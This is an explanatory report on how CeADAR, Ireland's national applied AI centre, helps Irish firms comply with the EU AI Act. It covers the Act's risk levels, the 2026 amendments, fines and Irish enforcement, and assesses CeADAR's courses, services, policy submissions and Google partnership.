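# CeADAR's support for Irish firms on the EU AI Act and AI ethics

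## CeADAR and what the AI Act asks of Irish firms

CeADAR is Ireland's national centre for applied artificial intelligence (AI). It began in 2013 at University College Dublin (UCD), which still hosts it, and receives its funding through the state agencies Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish companies, and IDA Ireland, which attracts foreign investment. The centre offers companies and public bodies training, advice, and help building and testing prototypes. It is also the country's hub for AI among Ireland's four European Digital Innovation Hubs (EDIHs), part of an EU-wide group of publicly funded centres that help smaller firms and public bodies adopt digital technology.

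The hub's services are free to eligible organisations because the EU's Digital Europe Programme and Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (the Department) jointly fund it. Public service organisations and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) are eligible. In EU law, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The hub had about €6 million over three years in its first phase. The second phase runs from 2026 to 2029 with €5.675 million, according to UCD's *CeADAR to receive €5.7M for phase two of EU programme* (2026).

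UCD expects the new phase to allow a significant scale-up, although the budget is slightly smaller than the last one. The hub services it lists all help firms adopt AI: technical expertise, testing before investment, skills development and support in finding investment. CeADAR also offers some help with the law, notably through a free online course on the EU's AI Act that it developed with the Department.

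### Roles and risk levels

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds firms in Ireland directly. A firm's obligations depend on its role and on what it uses the AI system for.

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. If a software company in Cork sells a tool for ranking job applicants and a hotel uses it to draw up a shortlist, the software company is the provider and has the heavier duties, while the hotel is the deployer.

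A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this can happen if the hotel sets a general chatbot to rank applicants, since that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Amendments of July 2026, available in full on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, then require the chatbot's original provider to help with documentation, known limitations and technical access. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A small firm that repurposes a general tool should therefore read the supplier's terms first, because it may have to produce the paperwork alone.

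The Act has four levels of risk. The top level covers banned practices, such as using software to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems come next. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or help to keep those products safe. The provider of a high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a quality management system before the product goes on sale. Deployers have fewer duties under Article 26, chiefly to follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, so users must be told that a customer-service chatbot is a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry no duties specific to their level.

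Most AI systems belong in that lowest group, according to the Department's guide for firms, *The EU AI Act and my organisation*. To check its own systems, a firm following the guide first lists every AI tool it uses, including those from outside vendors, and then works out the risk level of each.

### The dates that apply now

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in the summer of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for products, but the technical standards that providers rely on were late, as were many of the national authorities. The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted its position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 June. The Official Journal of the European Union published the final text on 24 July 2026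 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and it entered into force three days later. It confirms the two high-risk deadlines that the Council, which represents the member states, had backed in March.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes |
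| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The law firm COBALT warns in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the delay did not cover the transparency duties, which kept their date of August 2026. Only providers of older systems that generate synthetic content got extra time, until 2 December 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this extension applied only to marking that content.

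If a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant deadline, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also eased the rules for small providers. They may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the European Commission has yet to draw up under the new law. The bodies that certify high-risk systems will have to accept this form. Providers are to scale their quality management to the size of their firm. The amended definition of a safety component may matter more to manufacturers. It now excludes AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or quality control in a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

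### AI literacy

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 reaches more firms than any other duty in the Act, because it applies to providers and deployers at every level of risk. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that it covers organisations of any size and sector, including those whose only AI is a chatbot. The duty also extends to contractors and service providers who use AI on a firm's behalf.

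Before the Omnibus amended this article, firms had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the Official Journal text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reason is that the stricter duty suited some firms poorly and burdened smaller ones most. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* and the Department's main page on the law, *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, still describe the old duty, so a firm that relies on either will think the standard is higher than it is.

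Even under the weaker duty, a firm that does nothing is in breach. Its measures must take account of what staff already know, the setting in which they use the AI and the people on whom they use it. A general introductory course is reasonable for an office worker who drafts emails with a chatbot, but a recruiter who ranks applicants with AI probably needs more.

Article 4 now also requires the member states and the Commission to support firms' efforts, especially those of SMEs. CeADAR is a large part of Ireland's response. The Department's only link under the heading "AI literacy" is to CeADAR's course.

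### Fines

Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each with a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower for an SME. The table shows the limits for an SME with a turnover of €4 million, based on the amended article in *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Infringement | Ceiling in Article 99 | Limit at €4 million turnover |
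|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 |
| Listed duties, including transparency and most high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 |

In the middle row, the most the firm could pay is €120,000, because 3% of its €4 million turnover is less than €15 million. Without the rule for SMEs, the limit would be €15 million. The percentage gives the lower figure for any firm with a turnover under €500 million, so it sets the limit for almost every SME. The SME rule now also covers small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the SME category, on the second and third rows but not for banned practices.

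These are maximums. The authority must consider factors such as the gravity of the breach, the firm's size, whether the firm was negligent and how far it cooperated when setting a fine.

The regulation, which takes precedence, sets the third percentage at 1%. The Department gives it as 1.5%, which would make the limit €60,000 in this example.

Breaching Article 4, on AI literacy, does not in itself expose a firm to the €15 million tier of fines, because AI literacy is not among the duties that tier covers. The article is still enforceable. The European Commission assigns its supervision to national authorities, and Article 99 requires each country to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. These can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Training providers who sell courses by warning of a €15 million fine for untrained staff are overstating the risk.

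### Who enforces the Act in Ireland

Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 is now law. Firms' duties were already binding without it, but the State needed the Bill to create the new office, the regulators' powers and the system of penalties used to enforce them, as the parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The government published the Bill on 19 June 2026, and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July. Parliament passed no amendments, which the law firm Matheson called somewhat unusual in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The whole Act, except for two paragraphs of one definition, came into operation on 31 July under the Department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026).

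The Irish government chose to divide AI regulation among bodies that already supervise particular fields. The Department lists 15 of them, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Workplace Relations Commission, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and two government ministers. A firm deals with the body responsible for the field in which it sells or uses AI, so a firm active in several fields may deal with more than one. CeADAR is not on the list and has no power to approve a system or excuse a breach.

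The European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, including the big commercial chatbots. Its authority covers the developers, so an Irish firm that only uses such a chatbot still answers to the Irish authorities.

Under the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, an Irish regulator can first issue a notice ordering a firm to fix a problem, and can later prohibit or seize a product. Fines take longer. The regulator's officer notifies the firm of the suspected breach, and an independent adjudicator then decides whether there was one and how large the fine should be. The firm can appeal to the High Court. If it does not, the regulator must ask the court to confirm the decision before the fine can take effect. When deciding whether to confirm it, the court accepts the adjudicator's findings of fact but can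 reduce a fine that is manifestly disproportionate. The Central Bank follows its own procedure.

The AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann), an independent statutory body, coordinates all this. The Department dates its establishment to 2 August 2026, while IoD Ireland, the directors' institute, gives 31 July in *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*. In *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the Department named Paul Byrne, formerly of the Medical Council, as the office's first chief executive. Under the law, the minister appoints a board made up of a chairperson and six ordinary members. The government filled those posts at the start of August, The Irish Times reported in *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

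As of December 2026 the Office is the State's single point of contact on the AI Act. Its job is to keep the 15 authorities consistent with one another, help them share information and give them access to technical expertise. It also nominates the adjudicators. The minister can direct it to follow government policy on AI, but not in how it coordinates the regulators or in anything to do with fines.

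The Office is to host Ireland's regulatory sandbox, where firms can develop and test a system under supervision before they market it. The Department's page still gives the deadline as August 2026, but the Omnibus moved it to August 2027, so firms should check that the sandbox is open before planning to use it. The 2026 Act did not cover everything in the Omnibus, and the Department promised further legislation for the autumn.

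The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, also gave the Office the task of promoting AI innovation and literacy. CeADAR was already using public money to do this for smaller firms.

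## What CeADAR's training and services contain

CeADAR's main offering on the law is *AI for You: Introduction to AI and The EU AI Act* (2025), a free online course that it developed with the Department. The self-paced course is open to all Irish enterprises and public sector organisations. It has five modules, with a quiz after each lesson, and takes about three hours.

Dublin Chamber's *AI for You* (2025), a notice to businesses, invited registrations on 23 January 2025. CeADAR gives the publication date as 31 January, two days before the AI literacy duty took effect. According to Enterprise Ireland's *CeADAR*, a report on an event for firms in Dublin, the purpose was to help organisations with that duty.

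### The AI for You course

Modules 1 and 2 introduce the technology, covering what AI is, what an algorithm does, how developers train a model and why the data matters. Module 4 covers law and governance, and Module 5 covers emerging trends and ways to promote AI at work. CeADAR's public outline leaves out Module 3. The lessons it lists for the other four modules total almost two and a half hours, and Module 4 takes up nearly half of that time.

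| Lesson in Module 4 | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| AI and the Regulatory Landscape | 6:54 |
| The EU AI Act: An Overview | 7:07 |
| The EU AI Act: Risk Based Approach | 15:32 |
| The EU AI Act: Governance & Timeline | 11:15 |
| The EU AI Act: AI Literacy | 3:45 |
| Responsible And Trustworthy AI | 11:53 |
| The Evaluation Of AI Systems: Human Oversight | 5:26 |
| Organisational AI Policy | 5:03 |

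The eight lessons last about 67 minutes in total, 38 of which cover the Act by name. The lesson on risk is probably the most useful to a firm, since the firm's duties depend on the risk level of each system. The lesson's quarter of an hour is enough to learn the four levels and hear some examples, but not to work through the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the exceptions to it.

The training includes 12 minutes on ethics, in the lesson on responsible and trustworthy AI. The EU uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it, including transparency and human oversight. Human oversight also has its own short lesson. The ethical and legal material overlap there, because human oversight is a legal duty for high-risk systems.

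The lesson on organisational policy matches the advice in the Department's guide for firms to write internal rules for AI and make someone responsible for them. In the same guide, the Department advises firms to confirm that their AI suppliers comply with the Act and can provide the necessary documentation. No lesson title mentions suppliers or the duties of deployers, which most small firms are. The lessons may well cover both subjects, but the course doesn't appear to be designed around firms that buy all their AI.

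CeADAR states that the course is for information only, not legal advice, and encourages organisations to consult a lawyer about their own circumstances. It also tells prospective learners that the Act will have little effect on most organisations, particularly SMEs, because their systems are low-risk. That is generally fair, but it may not hold for small firms in recruitment or lending, where AI systems can be high-risk.

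It is unclear whether CeADAR has updated the course since the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Department has updated its page on the Act to cover the amendments and links to the course there, but does not say whether the lessons have changed.

If the lessons have not changed since January 2025, three of them are out of date. The timeline lesson would give too early a start date for the high-risk rules, which would do a firm little harm beyond needless hurry. The literacy lesson would describe the older, stricter duty. The risk lesson would have a more serious gap, because it would omit the two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. Learners should check dates and prohibited practices against the Department's page.

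### The prompting course and the compliance webinar

The second course, CeADAR's *Prompt Engineering for You* (2026), came out on 21 July 2026. It is also free and has five modules, which teach people to write better instructions for generative AI tools that produce text, images, audio and video. The longest lesson, at 28 minutes, covers "context engineering", which means choosing the background material to give a model along with the request.

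None of the listed lessons is about the AI Act, and CeADAR says the course is not legal or regulatory advice. The course is still relevant to the literacy duty, because its lessons cover generative AI and AI literacy, guarding against bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and evaluating prompts. For an office worker who drafts emails with a chatbot, these may be more useful than a lesson on risk categories. Those who finish get a certificate, according to Enterprise Ireland's *CeADAR launches fully funded course to help professionals use generative AI effectively*. The certificate is useful evidence that a firm has trained someone, but compliance with Article 4 depends on whether the training suited that person's job, which the certificate doesn't prove.

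CeADAR has also contributed to a webinar mainly about compliance, Enterprise Ireland's *Unpacking AI Compliance in Ireland*. The notice lists Julia Palma, a research programme manager at CeADAR, as a speaker alongside two people from the firm Vulcan Consulting and two from Enterprise Ireland. It is undated, but its mention of adjusted timelines suggests late 2025 or 2026. The five speakers were to cover firms' obligations, funding opportunities and competitive advantages in one hour, which leaves little time for any one company's questions.

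Palma co-edited *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, a market analysis by Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues, several of them from CeADAR. The centre therefore has staff who have studied the Act closely, whether or not it offers their time as a compliance service.

### Readiness assessments and prototypes

The published description of CeADAR's AI Readiness service is about adopting AI, not readiness for the Act. Irish Tech News reported that CeADAR's experts assess a company on eight "enabling dimensions": vision, strategy, in-house expertise, culture, IT infrastructure, data, ecosystem and execution. Law, data protection and ethics are not among them. After the assessment, the company receives a strategy roadmap, and CeADAR helps it choose uses for AI and build trial versions. An Enterprise Ireland voucher worth €9,000 went towards the cost.

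The announcement is undated but probably dates from between 2021 and 2023. It says the Covid pandemic spurred digitalisation and names Edward McDonnell as CeADAR's director. TechCentral.ie (2023) still listed McDonnell with the centre that October, when it reported CeADAR's selection as the EU hub for AI, which the announcement does not mention. If this dating is right, the service is older than the AI Act, which became law in 2024. A similar service has continued for CeADAR's member companies. Enterprise Ireland's *CeADAR*, a profile of the centre, says that it helps members benchmark their "AI maturity" and plan a strategy.

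Firms that come through the EU-funded hub start with a Digital Maturity Assessment, which shows the hub what they can already do. They can then book "test before invest" services. According to Enterprise Ireland's *European Digital Innovation Hubs in Ireland*, these typically end in a prototype, proof of concept or demonstration rather than a finished product. OECD's *CeADAR Technology Centre and CeADAR AI EDIH* (2025) also lists feasibility studies and an accelerator that gives AI start-ups technical and commercial support. The accelerator's first group of 11 start-ups finished in 2024.

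Enterprise Ireland opens these services to firms with fewer than 3,000 employees, so companies well above the SME limit can apply. The discount of up to 100% counts as state aid. A company and the rest of its group together may receive no more than €300,000 of this kind of aid over three years from all public bodies combined. A firm that has already had several grants should add them up before assuming a project will be free.

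A prototype project with CeADAR lets a firm try out an idea before most of the Act's duties arise, although CeADAR doesn't present it as legal help. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and data protection law applies throughout.

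The position changes if the firm completes the prototype and starts using it. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes a firm's first use of it for its own purposes, so a company that had only ever bought AI could go from deployer to provider.

### Reviews of a client's own systems

None of the public descriptions of CeADAR's work lists a service that classifies a client's AI system under the Act, finds gaps in its compliance or reviews its ethics. The centre's entry in the EU catalogue of hubs, European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *CeADAR*, lists prototyping, innovation management, technology transfer and several kinds of business support. TechCentral.ie's *CeADAR to receive €5.7m funding for phase two of European programme* (2026) describes the same kinds of services planned up to 2029.

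Enterprise Ireland's profile lists the "promotion of good AI governance and trustworthy AI" among CeADAR's areas of expertise, but describes no related service. Irish Tech News' *CeADAR host free AI event to help organisations transform operations* mentions "advisory services" alongside the maturity assessments, in a passage about digitalisation. An adviser may well answer a general question about the Act during a project, but a firm that needs a written classification or a compliance review would need to ask CeADAR whether it does them, because "readiness" does not necessarily include either.

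CeADAR's training can explain what classifying uses of AI involves, but the firm still has to do the classification. This is easy to misunderstand because Government of Ireland's *How AI and digital transformation applies to my organisation* (2026) lists CeADAR's training and the hubs' services as supports just below the statement that manufacturers must classify every use of AI. For the classification itself, the Department refers firms to the European Commission's Compliance Checker, an online tool that helps an organisation work out which duties apply to it.

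### An example: a recruitment firm with two AI systems

Suppose a recruitment firm with 40 staff has bought a tool that ranks CVs against a job description and a website chatbot that answers questions about vacancies. The firm is the deployer of both systems, and the two suppliers are the providers.

The CV-ranking tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* gives an "automated job matching and ranking tool" as an example of the recruitment uses in Annex III. The Act exempts some systems in listed uses when they pose no significant risk, but this tool is unlikely to qualify. The Commission rules out the exemption in a similar case, where a system's recommendations directly affect which candidates an employer sees. The tool would still be high-risk if the firm placed only contractors. *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission's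 draft guidelines cover freelancers and self-employed people as well as employees.

The chatbot is limited-risk, and its provider must make clear that it is a machine, as AKOS notes. The recruitment firm should still check that the notice appears on its site. It should also check who the provider is, because a firm that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider. Using the chatbot to screen out applicants would make it high-risk too.

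Most of the firm's work concerns the ranking tool. European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a deployer's duties in full:

- Use the tool according to the supplier's instructions, and give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- Make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the firm controls it.
- Monitor the tool. If it may present a risk even when used as instructed, stop using it and inform the supplier and the authority.
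- Report a serious incident immediately, to the supplier first. Under the Act's definition this includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in the rankings could count.
- Keep the automatic logs under the firm's control for at least six months.
- Tell candidates that the firm is using the tool on them, even if a recruiter makes the final decision.
- Use the supplier's information in any data protection impact assessment, the study of privacy risks that EU data protection law requires for some uses of personal data.
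- Cooperate with the authorities.

If the firm also ranks applicants for promotion within its own staff, it must first inform those workers and their representatives.

These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Under the rule for older systems, a tool already on the market by then would be exempt until its design changed significantly. The firm should ask its supplier about planned changes, since it may not notice a redesign that arrives as a software update. Data protection law and the literacy duty already apply.

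The next table compares these steps with what CeADAR offers. The second column is based on the lesson titles. The third is a judgement about what a prototype project could reasonably include, because CeADAR doesn't advertise help with these tasks.

| Step | *AI for You* | A CeADAR project | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and classify both systems | Yes, in general terms | No documented service | Firm; lawyer if it wants to rely on an exemption |
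| Train staff | Yes, the basics | Perhaps some technical training | Firm, with the supplier's material on the tool |
| Follow the instructions | No lesson listed | No | Firm; the supplier writes them |
| Assign human oversight | Yes, the principle | No | Firm |
| Check the input data | Background only | Perhaps, as a technical test | Firm |
| Monitor the tool and report problems | No lesson listed | Perhaps a trial of monitoring methods | Firm and supplier |
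| Keep logs | No lesson listed | Perhaps technical advice | Firm and supplier |
| Inform candidates | No lesson listed | No | Firm; lawyer for the wording |
| Assess data protection risks | No lesson listed | No | Firm, with the supplier's information; lawyer or data protection adviser |
| Chatbot notice | Probably, in the risk lesson | No | Supplier; firm checks it |

The course would be most useful to this firm at the start. It should lead the owner to suspect that the ranking tool is high-risk, which they might not have done before. After that, the supplier would be more useful than CeADAR, because it writes the instructions and knows how the tool produces its rankings. The firm would benefit from asking for that information before it renews the contract.

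A CeADAR project could help with a narrower question, such as whether the tool favours some groups of applicants. The firm might propose testing the tool on old applications, after removing the names and taking data protection advice. CeADAR's data scientists have the skills to do this, but the result would be technical evidence, not a finding that the firm complies with the Act.

The firm could also ask CeADAR to help it prototype its own ranking tool. If it then finished the tool and used it to select candidates once the high-risk rules apply, it would be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to meet the provider's heavier duties before using the tool, and produce the paperwork that a supplier would otherwise provide.

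## CeADAR's advice to government and its partners

In May 2024 the Department asked for views on how Ireland should implement the AI Act. CeADAR replied in July with a two-page submission that consists mostly of offers of help.

### The 2024 submission

The Department's first question was whether one central authority should enforce the Act or existing regulators should each cover their own sector. CeADAR took no side. It suggested that its experience of AI adoption in different sectors could help overcome coordination problems if the Department chose the second model, but did not explain how. CeADAR could plausibly train regulators' staff or advise them on technical questions, but it could not decide which regulator is responsible for a product, because that requires legal authority.

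CeADAR also wanted Ireland to become a leader in regulatory sandboxes. It belongs to a European community of experts who compare how their countries set up and manage sandboxes. It offered to use those contacts on Ireland's behalf but did not propose to run a sandbox itself.

A sandbox offers a firm benefits that a CeADAR prototype project cannot. The authority in charge advises on the Act's requirements, and under Article 57 it may not fine a firm for breaching the Act if the firm follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The Oireachtas also allowed participants to reuse personal data collected for other purposes when developing certain systems, which EU rules limit to fields of public interest such as health. A private recruitment tool would probably not qualify.

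The third offer concerned technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into ones that a provider can test. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) co-hosted a meeting of the European committee on AI standards in Dublin in February 2024, with over 80 experts, according to NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI*. CeADAR has experts on NSAI's AI subcommittee. CeADAR's submission doesn't name them or the standards they work on, so their influence is hard to judge.

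CeADAR would have had a larger role under each of these proposals. It did not answer the Department's question about where the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as data protection law, although small firms have to deal with those overlaps.

### Julia Palma and the other respondents

CeADAR's Julia Palma answered the consultation separately. The email does not mention the centre, so it is best read as a personal view.

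Palma preferred a central regulatory body that passes cases to specialists, "similar to the triage process in a hospital", because many AI products cross sectors. Palma gave the example of an internet-connected device sold with a healthcare claim, whose maker might otherwise have to approach several authorities. If the State preferred to proceed in stages, Palma would have started with the sectors that are easiest to regulate. Palma thought it dangerous not to regulate AI, but more dangerous to block useful developments.

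Palma also wanted help for small firms and public bodies, including health services, to take part in international standards committees. These organisations lack the resources and lobbying power of the largest technology companies. CeADAR did not raise this in its own submission, though it could use its seats on the NSAI subcommittee to help them take part.

The other respondents disagreed about the regulators too. An Post, the national postal operator, and the professional services firm PwC both recommended a central authority, while the Central Bank wanted to supervise AI in finance itself. The Department of Enterprise's *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation* covers all 62 submissions and finds no clear consensus, though many respondents suggested a "hybrid" of sectoral authorities and a central coordinating body. The government adopted such an arrangement,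 as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026) explains.

The Oireachtas text also includes something like Palma's triage, but only for complaints. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a breach of the Act, and the Office makes an initial assessment and can forward the complaint to the right regulator. A firm that doesn't know which regulator covers its product can reasonably start with the Office too, since it is the public's point of contact.

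CeADAR's main themes of coordination, sandboxes, ethics and training all appear in the Department's summary. This is weak evidence of influence, because the summary does not attribute opinions to particular respondents and others made similar points. Brightbeam, an Irish AI company, also called for sandboxes, along with document and technology toolkits for small firms. The summary includes several concerns that CeADAR left out, such as protection for workers, complaint procedures for individuals and enough resources for regulators. CeADAR works mainly with organisations adopting AI, which may explain these omissions.

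Support for a sandbox continued to grow after the consultation. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor and member of the government's AI Advisory Council, argued for one before parliament's AI committee in June 2025, Trinity College Dublin reported. The committee later endorsed setting up a sandbox scheme by August 2026, according to the law firm William Fry.

### CeADAR's place in the new system

The Irish law's provisions on the AI Office's functions and on sandboxes give CeADAR no role. The law only permits the Office to establish sandboxes and the minister to make regulations for them, although EU law obliges Ireland to have one by August 2027. The Office must also set up a co-operation forum, but its members are the authorities that enforce the Act, which do not include CeADAR.

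CeADAR does not appear to have a seat on the Office's board either. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) does not mention the centre in the members' biographies. The closest connection is Donal Rooney, a non-executive director of Enterprise Ireland, which helps fund CeADAR. Ahern and the computer scientist Alan Smeaton both joined the board from the AI Advisory Council. CeADAR was linked to that council through Bronagh Riordan, whom the Department described as chair of the centre's Industry Steering Board, but she is not on the new board.

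CeADAR could still become involved, because the Office can hire advisers or take public sector staff on secondment. Both bodies promote AI adoption, so they will also need to divide that work. Unless they announce an arrangement, a firm should not expect a CeADAR project to improve its chances of entering the sandbox, or treat CeADAR's advice as the Office's view.

### The 2025 report on trustworthy AI

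CeADAR's submission hardly mentions the Act's burden on small firms, but *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* discusses it repeatedly. The Big Data Value Association (BDVA), a European body of companies and research organisations, published this market analysis in December 2025. Palma co-edited it, and three of its many authors were from CeADAR. The centre also holds the association's "Gold i-Space" accreditation for innovation hubs, according to its European Digital Innovation Hubs Network entry.

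Byrne and colleagues name four groups of barriers to the growth of European AI: the cost and complexity of compliance, skills shortages, fragmented data and gaps in investment. For a small provider, these problems make one another worse. To show that a high-risk system treats people fairly, the provider needs representative data and staff who can test for bias. Small firms often lack the means to gather data across borders, and the specialists are scarce. They also have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the work.

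The paper recommends that the EU make compliance easier for SMEs, keep its rules consistent and give firms fair access to shared computing power and data. The Omnibus has since met part of the first recommendation by providing for simpler technical documentation, but it does not address the shortage of people who can write it.

They argue that trust can be a commercial advantage. Mistakes in healthcare or finance can do serious harm, so buyers in those sectors want evidence that a system is reliable, and a supplier that can explain and audit its product may win the contract. European firms have also had to prepare early for the AI Act, which could give them a head start if buyers elsewhere come to want the same assurances. Some firms can sell compliance tools that detect bias or manage risk. The paper puts the worldwide market for AI governance and risk management at about $2.1 billion in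 2023.

There is little evidence that trust brings commercial benefits, as the paper partly acknowledges. It says the EU's strategy assumes that compliance can be a market advantage, but calls this outcome "uncertain". Regulation may raise confidence, but it also creates costs and can slow experimentation. The paper adds that there are no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate field.

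The cited forecasts cover AI in general, and neither isolates what customers pay for trustworthiness. One has the European market growing by about 24% a year, from €26.3 billion in 2024 to €186 billion in 2033. Another, described as more bullish, puts it at €61 billion in 2030, which is less than the €96 billion or so that the first forecast implies for that year. The two probably measure different things.

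The argument is more persuasive for some Irish firms than for others. The Cork software company that sells a tool for ranking applicants can cite its bias tests in a tender, and a cautious employer may choose it for that reason. The hotel that uses the tool has less to gain, because few guests choose a hotel by how it recruits, so compliance is mostly a cost of using AI.

### What the partners contribute

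CeADAR's partners supply money, computing power and some of the expertise behind its services. The table draws on UCD, OECD and The Irish Times.

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The Department | Part of the hub's funding; joint development of the AI Act course |
| Enterprise Ireland | Delivery of the Department's funding; work with CeADAR on a plan to expand the centre |
| European Commission | EU funding through the Digital Europe Programme; the STEP Seal, a quality label for projects |
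| NovaUCD, UCD's centre for start-ups | Joint delivery of the AI accelerator |
| Irish Centre for High-End Computing (ICHEC) | Advanced computing and specialist expertise in the 2026–2029 phase |
| Google | AI tools, mentorship and up to €3 million in Google Cloud credits |

The Department's part in the course gives CeADAR a direct link to the officials who lead on the AI Act. The other contributions mainly help firms adopt AI. The STEP Seal, for instance, can help a project attract further funding, but it does not certify that CeADAR or its clients comply with the Act.

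### The Google agreement

CeADAR and Google signed their agreement in early 2025 at a meeting with the enterprise minister, Peter Burke. John Lonsdale, CeADAR's chief executive, told The Irish Times that the economic benefits of AI "won't happen automatically". He thought expertise from Ireland's technology sector, including Google's, could help firms train staff and adopt AI faster. The announcement came with an estimate that AI could add €40–45 billion to Ireland's GDP if businesses adopted it widely. Google, which has a commercial interest in firms believing that estimate, produced it with the consultancy Implement Consulting Group.

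Lonsdale's reasons concern skills and the pace of adoption, not whether a centre that firms rely on for impartial advice should also offer them one supplier's credits. CeADAR describes itself as not-for-profit, so it has no shareholders who would gain from steering clients to Google. A not-for-profit centre can still come to favour the supplier whose tools its staff know best and whose credits make projects cheaper.

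The credits are the part of the agreement most likely to affect a firm's choices. Their maximum value is more than half of the €5.675 million that the hub receives for its second phase, although they are not cash and firms may not use them all. Firms can spend them only on Google's cloud services. A firm that builds a prototype with them may find it easier to stay with Google than to rebuild the system elsewhere, even if CeADAR never recommended Google over its competitors.

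CeADAR can reduce this risk by comparing suppliers at the start of a project, or by using ICHEC's computers where they suit the work. A firm offered credits should ask which alternatives CeADAR considered, what the finished system would cost at full price and how hard it would be to move the system elsewhere. It should also ask Google for the same AI Act documentation it would want from any other supplier, because the partnership is no evidence that a particular product complies.

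### Help from ENTIRE and ADAPT

Firms can also get help with the Act from other Irish centres. ENTIRE, another of the country's four hubs, held a one-day workshop at University College Cork (UCC) on 2 May 2025. More than 80 people attended in person or online, according to UCC's *ENTIRE European Digital Innovation Hub Deliver EU AI Act Training Course* (2025), which also announced repeat sessions for 29 May and 26 June.

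The workshop covered many of the same topics as CeADAR's three-hour course, including the basics of AI, ethics and the Act. It also covered how to evaluate a system's robustness, performance, fairness and bias. Participants could ask questions of the teacher, Barry O'Sullivan, who had been vice-chair of the EU expert group that wrote the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. CeADAR's course has the advantage that staff can take it at any time.

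ENTIRE also introduced participants to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which the same expert group published in 2020. An organisation answers questions about its own system under each of the seven requirements. One question under human oversight, for example, is whether someone can stop the system safely. The recruitment firm could use such questions to decide what to ask the supplier of its CV-ranking tool. The list is voluntary and older than the Act, so completing it does not prove compliance. UCC considers the workshop enough preparation for assessing a system against the seven requirements, but a beginner would probably still need a specialist to test a complex system for bias.

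ADAPT, a research centre whose members include Trinity College Dublin and Dublin City University, offers a tool for assessing the risks of a particular AI system. According to ADAPT's *Interpreting the EU AI Act for Industry*, the tool uses five pieces of information about the system: its sector, its purpose, its technical capability, its users and the people it affects. For the CV-ranking software, the recruitment firm would enter employment as the sector, ranking applicants as the purpose, recruiters as the users and applicants as the people affected. Under technical capability, it would describe how the software compares CVs with the job description. For the website chatbot, the sector would be the same but the purpose would be to answer questions, which is the main reason its risk level is lower.

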